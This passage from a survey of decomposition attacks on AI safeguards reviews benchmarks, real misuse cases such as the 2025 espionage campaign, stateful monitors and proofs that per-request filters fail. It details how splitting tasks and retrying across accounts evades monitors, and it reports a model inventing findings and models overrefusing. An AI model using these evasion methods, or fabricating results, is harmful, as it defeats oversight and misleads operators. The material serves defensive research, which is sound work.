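| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller models from the same companies. Refusals account for only about a third of GPT-5.6-sol's failures and a quarter of Claude Opus 5's. The rest were failures to carry out the work, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

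Dividing the tasks also made them easier to carry out. The clearest evidence is from Qwen3-Coder-30B, which seldom refused. Of the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed about 21% when they were whole and 33% when they were divided. Fewer refusals are therefore probably not the only reason completion rose in the other rows.

### What makes a piece harmless

These results are counterexamples to closure under combination only if the pieces were harmless. At a minimum, someone who reads one piece and any file it refers to, but not the other pieces, should find nothing that breaks the policy. A stricter standard also requires that people commonly send such requests for ordinary reasons. Whether the model made a difference is a separate question, which requires comparing what the requester did with the model to what they could have done without it.

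| Study | Evidence that the pieces were harmless | Comparison without the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The researchers' design | Weak model, with the task whole and divided |
| Brown and colleagues | Whether the strong model answered them | Weak model, with the question whole |
| Kothamasu and colleagues | Three guard models, and one person for 150 pieces | Weak model, with the task whole |

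Two strong models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, answered only 42% and 48% of Brown and colleagues' pieces. The models may have been overcautious about biology, but many of the pieces may have been harmful, so the success rates alone don't show that harmless answers were enough.

DeCompBench provides better evidence that the pieces look harmless on their own. Three models built to label harmful text, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the pieces benign, respectively. Each model was given one piece at a time, without the original task or the neighbouring pieces. One person then labelled a random 150 pieces, and these labels matched the three models' labels on 142, 148 and 146 pieces, respectively.

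Agreement is almost certain to be high when nearly every piece gets the same label. Two labellers who each called a random 3% of the pieces harmful would agree 94% of the time, about as often as the annotator agreed with Llama Guard 4. The check is therefore weak evidence that the guards can find the harmful pieces.

Qwen3Guard would have flagged about five pieces in a sample of 150, and the annotator disagreed with two of its labels, so the annotator probably called no more than about seven pieces harmful, or 5%. At that rate, the full set would contain at most about 76 harmful pieces. Even if each belonged to a different task, about 70% of the tasks would still consist entirely of harmless pieces. Sampling error could lower that figure, but closure would still fail for many of the tasks.

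A larger doubt is that the guards judged only the wording of the pieces. "Post the letter in the blue folder" is harmless as a sentence, but not if the folder contains the insulting letter to the neighbour. Some of DeCompBench's pieces refer to files in this way, so a label based on the wording alone can be wrong. An agent that opens the folder and still posts the letter has failed to detect harm that was in its input, like the models that received a whole request in fragments.

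None of the three studies measures how often ordinary users send such pieces, which matters for deciding what to do about them. If a thousand people send a request for ordinary reasons for every one who uses it in a harmful task, refusing it turns away a thousand harmless users for each harmful one. If the ratio is one to one, a company might reasonably forbid the request, in line with the keystone principle. DeCompBench builds its tasks from 335 neutral operations, such as reading a database table. Many of these are surely common, but a particular request that uses a common operation can still be rare.

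Jones and colleagues made the fullest comparison of what the safeguarded model added, because they gave the weak model both the whole task and the divided one. Kothamasu and colleagues gave the 253 whole tasks to a Llama model with its safeguards removed. It refused none and completed none, but they didn't test it on the pieces. It might have completed many of them, in which case the requester didn't need a safeguarded agent. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which anyone can download, completed almost a third of the divided tasks.

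A person might also complete some parts of a harmful task without a model. Brown and colleagues open their paper with the case of a man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT several separate questions. One was whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which he could have found with a search engine. The question was part of a harmful plan, but the answer probably added little to what he could do.

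### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

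The group's software divided each operation into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. By Anthropic's account, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the instances lacked the wider context. The software kept track of the operation and collected the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

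But the operators also lied about their purpose, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic says "the key was role-play" at this stage. The lie added a false protective part to the requests, because testing a network's defences is acceptable when its owner has agreed. Some of the tasks, such as checking whether a password works, are hard to call harmless without such a purpose.

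The case shows that a capable group split its work into separate requests in a real operation, and that the safeguards did not stop it in time. It can't show how much the splitting contributed, because the group also gave a false purpose and nobody ran the operation with only one of these tactics. One incident also can't show how common such operations are or how many similar attempts failed. The account comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product.

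### Cases reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several comparable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In the case closest to a comparison of whole and divided requests, an Iranian operator was building tools to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards "performed less consistently" when the operator spread the work over smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those sessions, and the requests in them were different, so the size of the effect is unknown.

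A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons also spread its work over many sessions so that no single one revealed the full aim. It hid the software's purpose too, so this case, like the espionage case, combines division with deception. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

The pieces look most ordinary in the case of a Russian buyer who was obtaining restricted goods through other countries. Anthropic calls the requests "individually mundane", since they were for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. A filter that refused such requests would also refuse many legitimate businesses. But the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the plan as a way around European trade controls, and a filter could have caught those requests.

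In other cases, no single exchange reveals the harm, even though no one has split a task into parts. A Chinese company ran dating apps on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 users talked to them in two weeks. Anthropic says that the instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing product and that individual exchanges didn't reveal the deception. The apps were harmful because users believed they were talking to real people.

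Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case where the harm comes from volume. Three Chinese AI companies collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. A typical prompt "may seem benign on its own", and a hundred like it might too. As with the list of missile silos, it is hard to say how many prompts it takes before the collection becomes harmful.

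All these cases come from one company, Anthropic, which chose the most notable of those it had detected. They show that people do divide harmful work and sometimes get help with it. We can't tell from them how often this succeeds, because they don't include operations that Anthropic never noticed.

### Why erase-and-check's certificate does not apply

The certificate covers only prompts that contain the whole harmful request. When a task is divided, there may be no such prompt, and deleting words from one prompt can't add words from another. In DeCompBench, no subtask contains the text of the whole task.

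Joining the prompts into one text restores the guarantee only if deleting words from that text happens to leave a harmful request. If a user sends "Write an insulting letter" and then "Address it to my neighbour", deleting "Address it" from the joined text leaves "Write an insulting letter to my neighbour", which the filter can flag. But no deletion from Maya's three questions leaves "Is there a surprise party for me?", because they don't contain the words "surprise" or "party". She works out the secret from the answers.

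Monotone harmfulness, the assumption that a harmless request stays harmless when words are deleted, doesn't help detect divided tasks either. If it holds, a perfectly accurate filter that deletes words and checks what remains will find nothing to flag in a harmless piece, so it misses every task divided into harmless pieces. If it fails, the filter may flag a harmless piece after deleting the part that made it harmless, but it would flag the same piece from someone with no harmful plan.

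## Can a filter that sees more than one request judge reliably?

Filters that receive harmless pieces one at a time let them through, perhaps because the filters receive too little information. If so, the fact that harmless pieces can combine into something harmful is a reason to use stateful filters, which remember earlier requests or answers, rather than to give up on filtering.

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) supports this argument with attacks spread over the steps of several cooperating AI agents. When each step looked harmless, monitors that scored one step at a time caught at most 3% of the attacks, and allowing false alarms on 10% of harmless runs instead of 1% made almost no difference. A monitor that read the assembled whole caught every attack at both rates, but it had been trained on examples of attacks. A one-class monitor, trained only on ordinary runs,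 rated an attack more suspicious than a harmless run about 87% of the time.

### Adding up scores and reading the pieces together

A filter with access to the whole conversation can still be unreliable. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that gives each turn a harm score and keeps a running total, which rises when turns score higher than normal. It raised an alarm slightly less often in conversations where an attack succeeded (306 of 2,526, or 12.1%) than in clean ones (523 of 3,474, or 15.1%).

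This monitor received every turn, but its design still assumes that harmless turns can't combine into a harmful conversation. The argument that unclassified facts can't add up to a secret rests on the same assumption. If each turn scores zero, so does the conversation. Running totals have a strong mathematical guarantee, but only when the turns of an attack score higher on average than ordinary turns, which they may not if each turn is harmless on its own.

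Adding up suspicion across requests can work when the pieces are at least slightly suspicious. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught the task, while monitors that were just given more history missed it.

### Monitors that link requests from different accounts

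Two monitors from 2026 look for related requests across a whole service. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one that works in three steps:

1. A standard monitor scores each new request for suspicion, using only the conversation it belongs to.
2. The system groups that conversation with similar ones from other accounts.
3. If the request is suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse.

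Few requests reach the third step, so about 99% of traffic is barely delayed. The test used hacking exercises divided among accounts and hidden in ordinary traffic. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the service has no reliable information about users. They trained a small model to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even when their subjects differ. TwinGate blocks a new request if it lands close enough to an earlier one. It uses a second, untrained model to recognise near-copies of earlier requests and gives them the same verdict as before, so that a popular harmless question isn't blocked just because it is repeated.

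TwinGate can't stop the first piece of a task because it has nothing to compare that piece with. On average, it first intervened at piece 2.65, after the requester had received one or two answers. Requiring two similar earlier requests instead of one reduced the share of harmful tasks caught from 77% to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%.

| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful cases caught | False alarms |
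|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of harm scores | One conversation | 12.1% of successful attacks | 15.1% of conversations |
| Standard monitor | One conversation | 75.0% of campaigns | 2.72% of conversations |
| Grouping across accounts | Similar conversations | 81.1–87.2% of campaigns | 2.35–3.09% of conversations |
| Grouping, with ten times as much ordinary traffic | Similar conversations | 65.8% of campaigns | 1.47% of conversations |
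| TwinGate | All stored requests | Over 76% of tasks | Under 0.2% of requests |

With the larger amount of ordinary traffic, the standard monitor caught 55% of campaigns at the same false-alarm rate of 1.47%, so linking accounts helped in both settings. Brown and colleagues' monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because people reused similar prompts under different accounts. But they say it doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on attacks leaving enough related traces.

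A company can tolerate stopping only a small share of harmless traffic, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. TwinGate's limit of 0.2% would allow up to 2,000 wrongful refusals per million harmless requests. Sun and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests, and its false-alarm rate exceeded 10%.

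### Why one request isn't enough

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove what a filter has to remember, whatever model it uses. Their argument starts from an ambiguous fragment, a request that meets three conditions:

- After one series of earlier messages, from an honest user, an answer is useful and a refusal is useless.
- After another series, from a user with a harmful aim, an answer completes the harm and a refusal prevents it.
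- The request is harmless by itself.

Suppose a user pastes a letter into a conversation and then writes "Address this letter to my neighbour". The request is safe if the letter is a birthday greeting, but if it is a string of insults with no target, addressing it to the neighbour produces the letter that the example policy forbids.

A stateless filter sees only the current request, so it can't both prevent all harm and help the honest user:

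1. The filter receives the same words in both conversations. It must therefore let the request through with the same probability, p, in both.
2. In the conversation with the insults, harm follows whenever the request gets through, so its probability is at least p.
3. Preventing all harm therefore requires p = 0.
4. If p = 0, the filter always refuses the honest user too.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the conflict. If the filter lets the request through half the time, the honest user gets help half the time and the other user succeeds at least half the time.

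The theorem's conditions have to hold whatever the model replied earlier, so the user in the example supplies the letter. If the model had written it, the filter could have prevented the harm by refusing the initial request, "Write an insulting letter". The theorem wouldn't apply in that case, but the filter would be following the keystone principle, and honest users would be just as badly affected.

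### Why a fixed window can fail

A filter that reads only the last few messages has the same problem whenever the deciding message came earlier. For example, two ten-message conversations might differ only in the first message, where one user pastes the greeting and the other pastes the insults. When the tenth message arrives, a filter that reads the latest nine receives identical text in both conversations. It must therefore treat both users alike, and the earlier proof still applies.

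A longer window would be enough for this example, but an even longer conversation would exceed that window too. La Malfa and colleagues put only the user's messages in the window. If it also contained the system's replies, the system could keep an important fact in the window by repeating it in every reply, and the window would no longer limit the system's memory.

### What a running summary has to keep

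The alternative is a running summary that the filter updates after each message. La Malfa and colleagues call this summary a watchman. It needn't store the conversation, but it must always contain enough information to determine whether the current request is safe to answer.

They define a request as unsafe to answer if answering it now could lead to harm even if the filter refused everything afterwards. Two histories may share a summary only if the same requests are unsafe to answer after each. The filter then refuses unsafe requests and answers the others.

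This prevents all harm. In any finished conversation, the last request that the filter answered was safe to answer, and the filter refused everything after it, so by definition no harm followed. If the filter answered nothing, the theorem assumes that no harm followed.

The filter is also useful if two more conditions hold. Requests that honest users need must be safe to answer, and one answer must suit all the honest users who share a summary and a request. The first condition fails if an honest user and a harmful one have identical histories, because even a perfect summary can't distinguish them.

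### Many states but few bits

An exact summary may need a huge number of states. Suppose completing a task becomes harmful once all m of its pieces have appeared. The summary must then distinguish every subset of pieces that could have appeared so far, which takes 2ᵐ states.

A filter that gave any two different subsets of the pieces the same summary would make a mistake. Suppose the summary is the same after Maya has asked about the evening and the restaurant as after she has asked only about the restaurant. If she now asks about the friends, the first history contains all three pieces and the second doesn't. The filter can't distinguish them, because it has applied the same update to the same summary.

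With 20 pieces, the filter can store its state as 20 ticks or blanks, one for each piece, even though there are 1,048,576 possible states. La Malfa and colleagues also point out that 2ᵐ states require only m bits of memory.

It may be harder to find out whether any combination of the stored pieces is harmful. If the filter can only query an oracle about one subset at a time, and the answers follow no pattern, it may have to check all 2ᵐ subsets of m pieces. But if adding a piece can never make a harmful collection safe, as with capabilities when nothing restrains them, one query about the full collection is enough.

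Real summaries make mistakes, but the theory puts bounds on their effect. If a monitor wrongly treats an unsafe history as safe at most 1% of the time, the chance of harm over ten turns is at most 10%. If it wrongly refuses useful requests at most 5% of the time, honest users keep at least 95% of the help they would get with an exact summary, provided the benefits of separate answers add up. But an attacker who finds one of the rare mistakes can use it again, so a low average error rate on ordinary examples doesn't guarantee safety.

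La Malfa and colleagues also trained models to resist such attacks in conversations, where the model's input includes the earlier turns. The next table compares each model before and after this training, when attacked by a model that had no special training.

| Model and test set | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, held-out examples | 17.0% → 7.7% | 0% → 0.3% |
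| Qwen3.6-35B, AdvBench | 22.4% → 7.1% | 1.9% → 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, WildJailbreak | 15.4% → 7.3% | 1.4% → 6.7% |
| Gemma4-26B, held-out examples | 63.0% → 48.5% | 0% → 5.8% |
| Gemma4-26B, AdvBench | 69.9% → 52.5% | 0% → 5.5% |
| Gemma4-26B, WildJailbreak | 42.1% → 36.2% | 0.1% → 10.6% |

Training helped in every row, though some of the gain probably came from refusing more requests of every kind. Gemma still failed often, even with the whole conversation available.

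### When two records look the same

A summary is useful only if the filter can identify which requests belong in it. Suppose three accounts on the family's assistant each ask one of Maya's three questions. Three relatives might be asking for their own reasons, or Maya might be using all three accounts and putting the answers together. The words, times and account names would be the same in both cases.

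Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no filter limited to this record can tell the two worlds apart. A filter's decisions depend only on the record and perhaps on chance, so it makes the same decisions in both worlds. If it lets all three answers through, Maya learns about the party in only one of the two worlds. The paper shares its first author with TwinGate.

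A more capable language model doesn't change this, because anything a filter can calculate from the record, such as a suspicion score, a summary or a draft answer, will also be the same in both worlds. The record doesn't show that one person receives all three answers.

The filter could still refuse one of the questions to everyone. How many honest people this affects depends on how many want the same answer. Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces, and for each attacker's request there are 20, 50 and 200 ordinary requests for the same pieces. Stopping one piece is enough, so the cheapest choice is the one with 20. If the filter can't distinguish the attacker's request from those 20, and the attacker makes one attempt, the lowest possible success rate is

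success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the expected number of ordinary requests refused and D is 20. Refusing ten ordinary requests halves the attacker's chance. Suppose the company will refuse at most 1% of the 270 ordinary requests, or 2.7 on average. The attacker then succeeds 86.5% of the time. When a filter protects several tasks at once, D is the sum of these smallest numbers.

### Ninety-one tasks with matched harmless requests

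To test this, Sun and colleagues started with 500 synthetic programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They kept a task only if commercial models refused it when whole, and a smaller model could complete it with answers to separate requests but not alone. They also needed at least ten harmless requests for every piece of a task, which left 91.

The result was 11,393 harmless requests, each matched to a request in an attack. Each asked for the same working piece of code as its match, and the answer had to pass the same tests, but nobody combined that code with the other pieces. The experiment then varied which of the matching requests belonged to the attacker, so that a filter couldn't succeed by recognising a style of wording.

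Each policy could refuse at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The comparison covered ten policies: eight realistic filters, no defence, and one privileged filter that had an exact list of what every request provided. The table gives some of the results for a single attempt.

| Policy | Successful attacks | Matched harmless requests refused | Unrelated requests refused |
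|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grouping similar requests | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Summary of earlier requests, read with the current one | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact record of all pieces supplied | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Reference: a filter told who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the ten policies stopped the attacks while staying within both caps. The filter with the exact record stopped them all, but only by refusing more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. When the same filter kept a separate record for each account, it refused none of the matched requests but missed every attack that used a new account for each piece. The reference filter in the last row isn't one of the ten, since no real service has its information, but it shows that the missing fact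 would have been enough to stop the attacks within both caps.

The realistic filters could often recognise what a request was for. Five of eight scoring methods ranked a relevant request above an unrelated one about 97% to 99% of the time. But once the 162-character opening shared by the matched harmless requests was excluded, all eight did little better than guessing at telling those requests from the original attacks. Several had seemed able to tell them apart only because of that opening.

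The filter's task was easier when ordinary requests came from accounts it had seen before and the attacker's didn't. In a calculation that assumed perfect knowledge of the pieces, the filter could then stop every single-attempt attack by refusing about 0.8% of matched requests, compared with 17.5% if everyone used new accounts. This advantage shrank with repeated attempts. Under the 1% cap, the attacker succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen.

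A separate check on settings that favoured the defence gave a similar result. Two realistic filters stayed within the caps, and on the first attempt 9% of attacks succeeded against one and 0% against the other. After one retry, about 99% succeeded against both.

### Why the monitors seemed to do better

These results at first seem to conflict with TwinGate's catch rate of over 76% and the even higher rates for grouping across accounts. The main difference is probably the harmless traffic. In the earlier tests, it consisted largely of ordinary conversations and tasks unrelated to the attacks, so a monitor could do well by recognising what the pieces were for. With matched requests, recognising this is no longer enough. The new tasks also differed from those TwinGate had trained on, which may explain part of its failure.

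Which test is closer to real use depends on how many honest people want the same pieces. When there were as many matched harmless requests as attack requests, the filter that read a summary held the success rate of single attempts to 40% on tasks unlike those it was built on. When there were more than eleven times as many, no filter within the caps held that rate below 99%. Nobody has measured this ratio on a real service, and Sun and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't show how common such traffic is. The ratio probably varies widely, since thousands of people may ask how to read a database table and very few may want specialised laboratory advice.

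### Judging the answer instead of the request

A filter can also check the model's answer. The polite letter then passes because it contains no insult, whatever the request would mean without "not". The filter may also catch the letter addressed to the neighbour in a later turn, because the final answer contains both the insult and the name. It still needs the request to judge the sketch letter, because the same insults could be meant for the stage or to be sent to the neighbour.

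Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared labels for prompts with labels for answers. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and collected 41,944 prompt-answer pairs. The two labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs. More than half of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful.

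A harmful request is still harmful when a model refuses it and the answer is safe, so this doesn't mean that half the prompt labels were wrong. Many of the "malicious" prompts were also attempts to override a model's instructions, which is different from asking for something harmful. The comparison is better evidence about what a filter needs to predict. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven, so a label on the prompt can't show which model will give a harmful answer.

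Reading the answer made classifiers more accurate. The best was Meta's Llama Guard 3, which Mishra and colleagues trained further on their own data. It caught 87.6% of the harmful answers, and 74.9% of its alarms were correct, which works out at false alarms on about 1.1% of safe exchanges. With about a third of the answer, the five classifiers reached 85–95% of the score they achieved with all of it. (The score combines how many harmful answers a classifier catches with how many of its alarms are right.)

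A service could therefore stop a harmful answer while the model was still writing it. Mishra and colleagues didn't run such a system from start to finish, so they have no figures for how many safe answers it would interrupt or how much harmful text it would release before stopping an answer. They used single prompts and models of at most 27 billion parameters, and they note that the harmful part of an answer might come after the filter's last check.

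Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma can both read a request together with its answer, and Qwen3Guard has a version that checks answers as the model writes them. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation history and the proposed answer and blocks the first answer that would make the harm possible. *THRD* (2026) instead checks each answer after the user has received it and uses the verdict at the next turn. A harmful answer can therefore reach the user before it is caught, but *THRD* argues that a single helpful reply seldom completes the harm. It also supports judging answers separately from writing them, because models recognise harmful content better when evaluating a text than when writing one.

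None of this shows who will combine answers from separate accounts. Brown and colleagues cite Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and Google's probes for Gemini as examples of the effort companies put into safety monitors. But they argue that monitors that score one transcript at a time can't find misuse spread over several accounts.

Filters that read only prompts also face a computational limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, if certain cryptographic puzzles exist, some models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones.

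### Adding information that the text lacks

The two-worlds proof applies only to services that rely on the record of requests. Sun and colleagues accept that a service can avoid the proof's conclusion by learning who receives the answers, limiting what people can obtain, or controlling what they do with it. Each of these has drawbacks that a better text filter wouldn't have.

Identity checks address the problem most directly. If the assistant knows that Maya is behind all three accounts, it can put her questions into one summary, and the theory of running summaries applies again. But every honest user then has to identify themselves and accept that the service keeps a record of what they asked. TwinGate works without names but still depends on stored requests, and the TwinGate paper warns that keeping them indefinitely would violate privacy principles. In tests, TwinGate worked almost as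 well when it could store only a quarter as many records as there were requests, so a service may be able to delete or merge much of the history.

A service's identity checks also can't link a request to one that the same person sent to another company or to a model running on their own computer. They don't reveal when two people with genuine accounts plan to share their answers, either. Credentials that prove someone is a distinct person without revealing their name could reduce the loss of privacy, but they would leave both gaps.

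Charging for new accounts or limiting retries makes it harder to keep trying. This could matter a lot where the defence works well on the first attempt, as it did with familiar accounts. But these measures also affect people who try again after a wrongful refusal, and a fee that a well-funded group can easily afford may keep out a student.

A company can instead offer the most dangerous pieces only to people it has vetted. In the example with 20 ordinary requests for a piece, suppose 15 come from people who pass the vetting and the attacker doesn't. The attack then fails, and five ordinary requests go unanswered instead of 20. If few honest people can pass, restricting access is little better than refusing the piece to everyone. Restricted access makes the most sense for pieces that few people need and whose users are easy to verify.

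Control over use suits agents better than advice. A service that posts letters itself can check the finished, addressed letter just before sending it, however many requests went into writing it. This works only if the user doesn't get a copy, since anyone who has the text can post it themselves. There may be no later step to control when the assistant only provides information. Once Maya has the three answers, she can work out the secret without using the assistant again.
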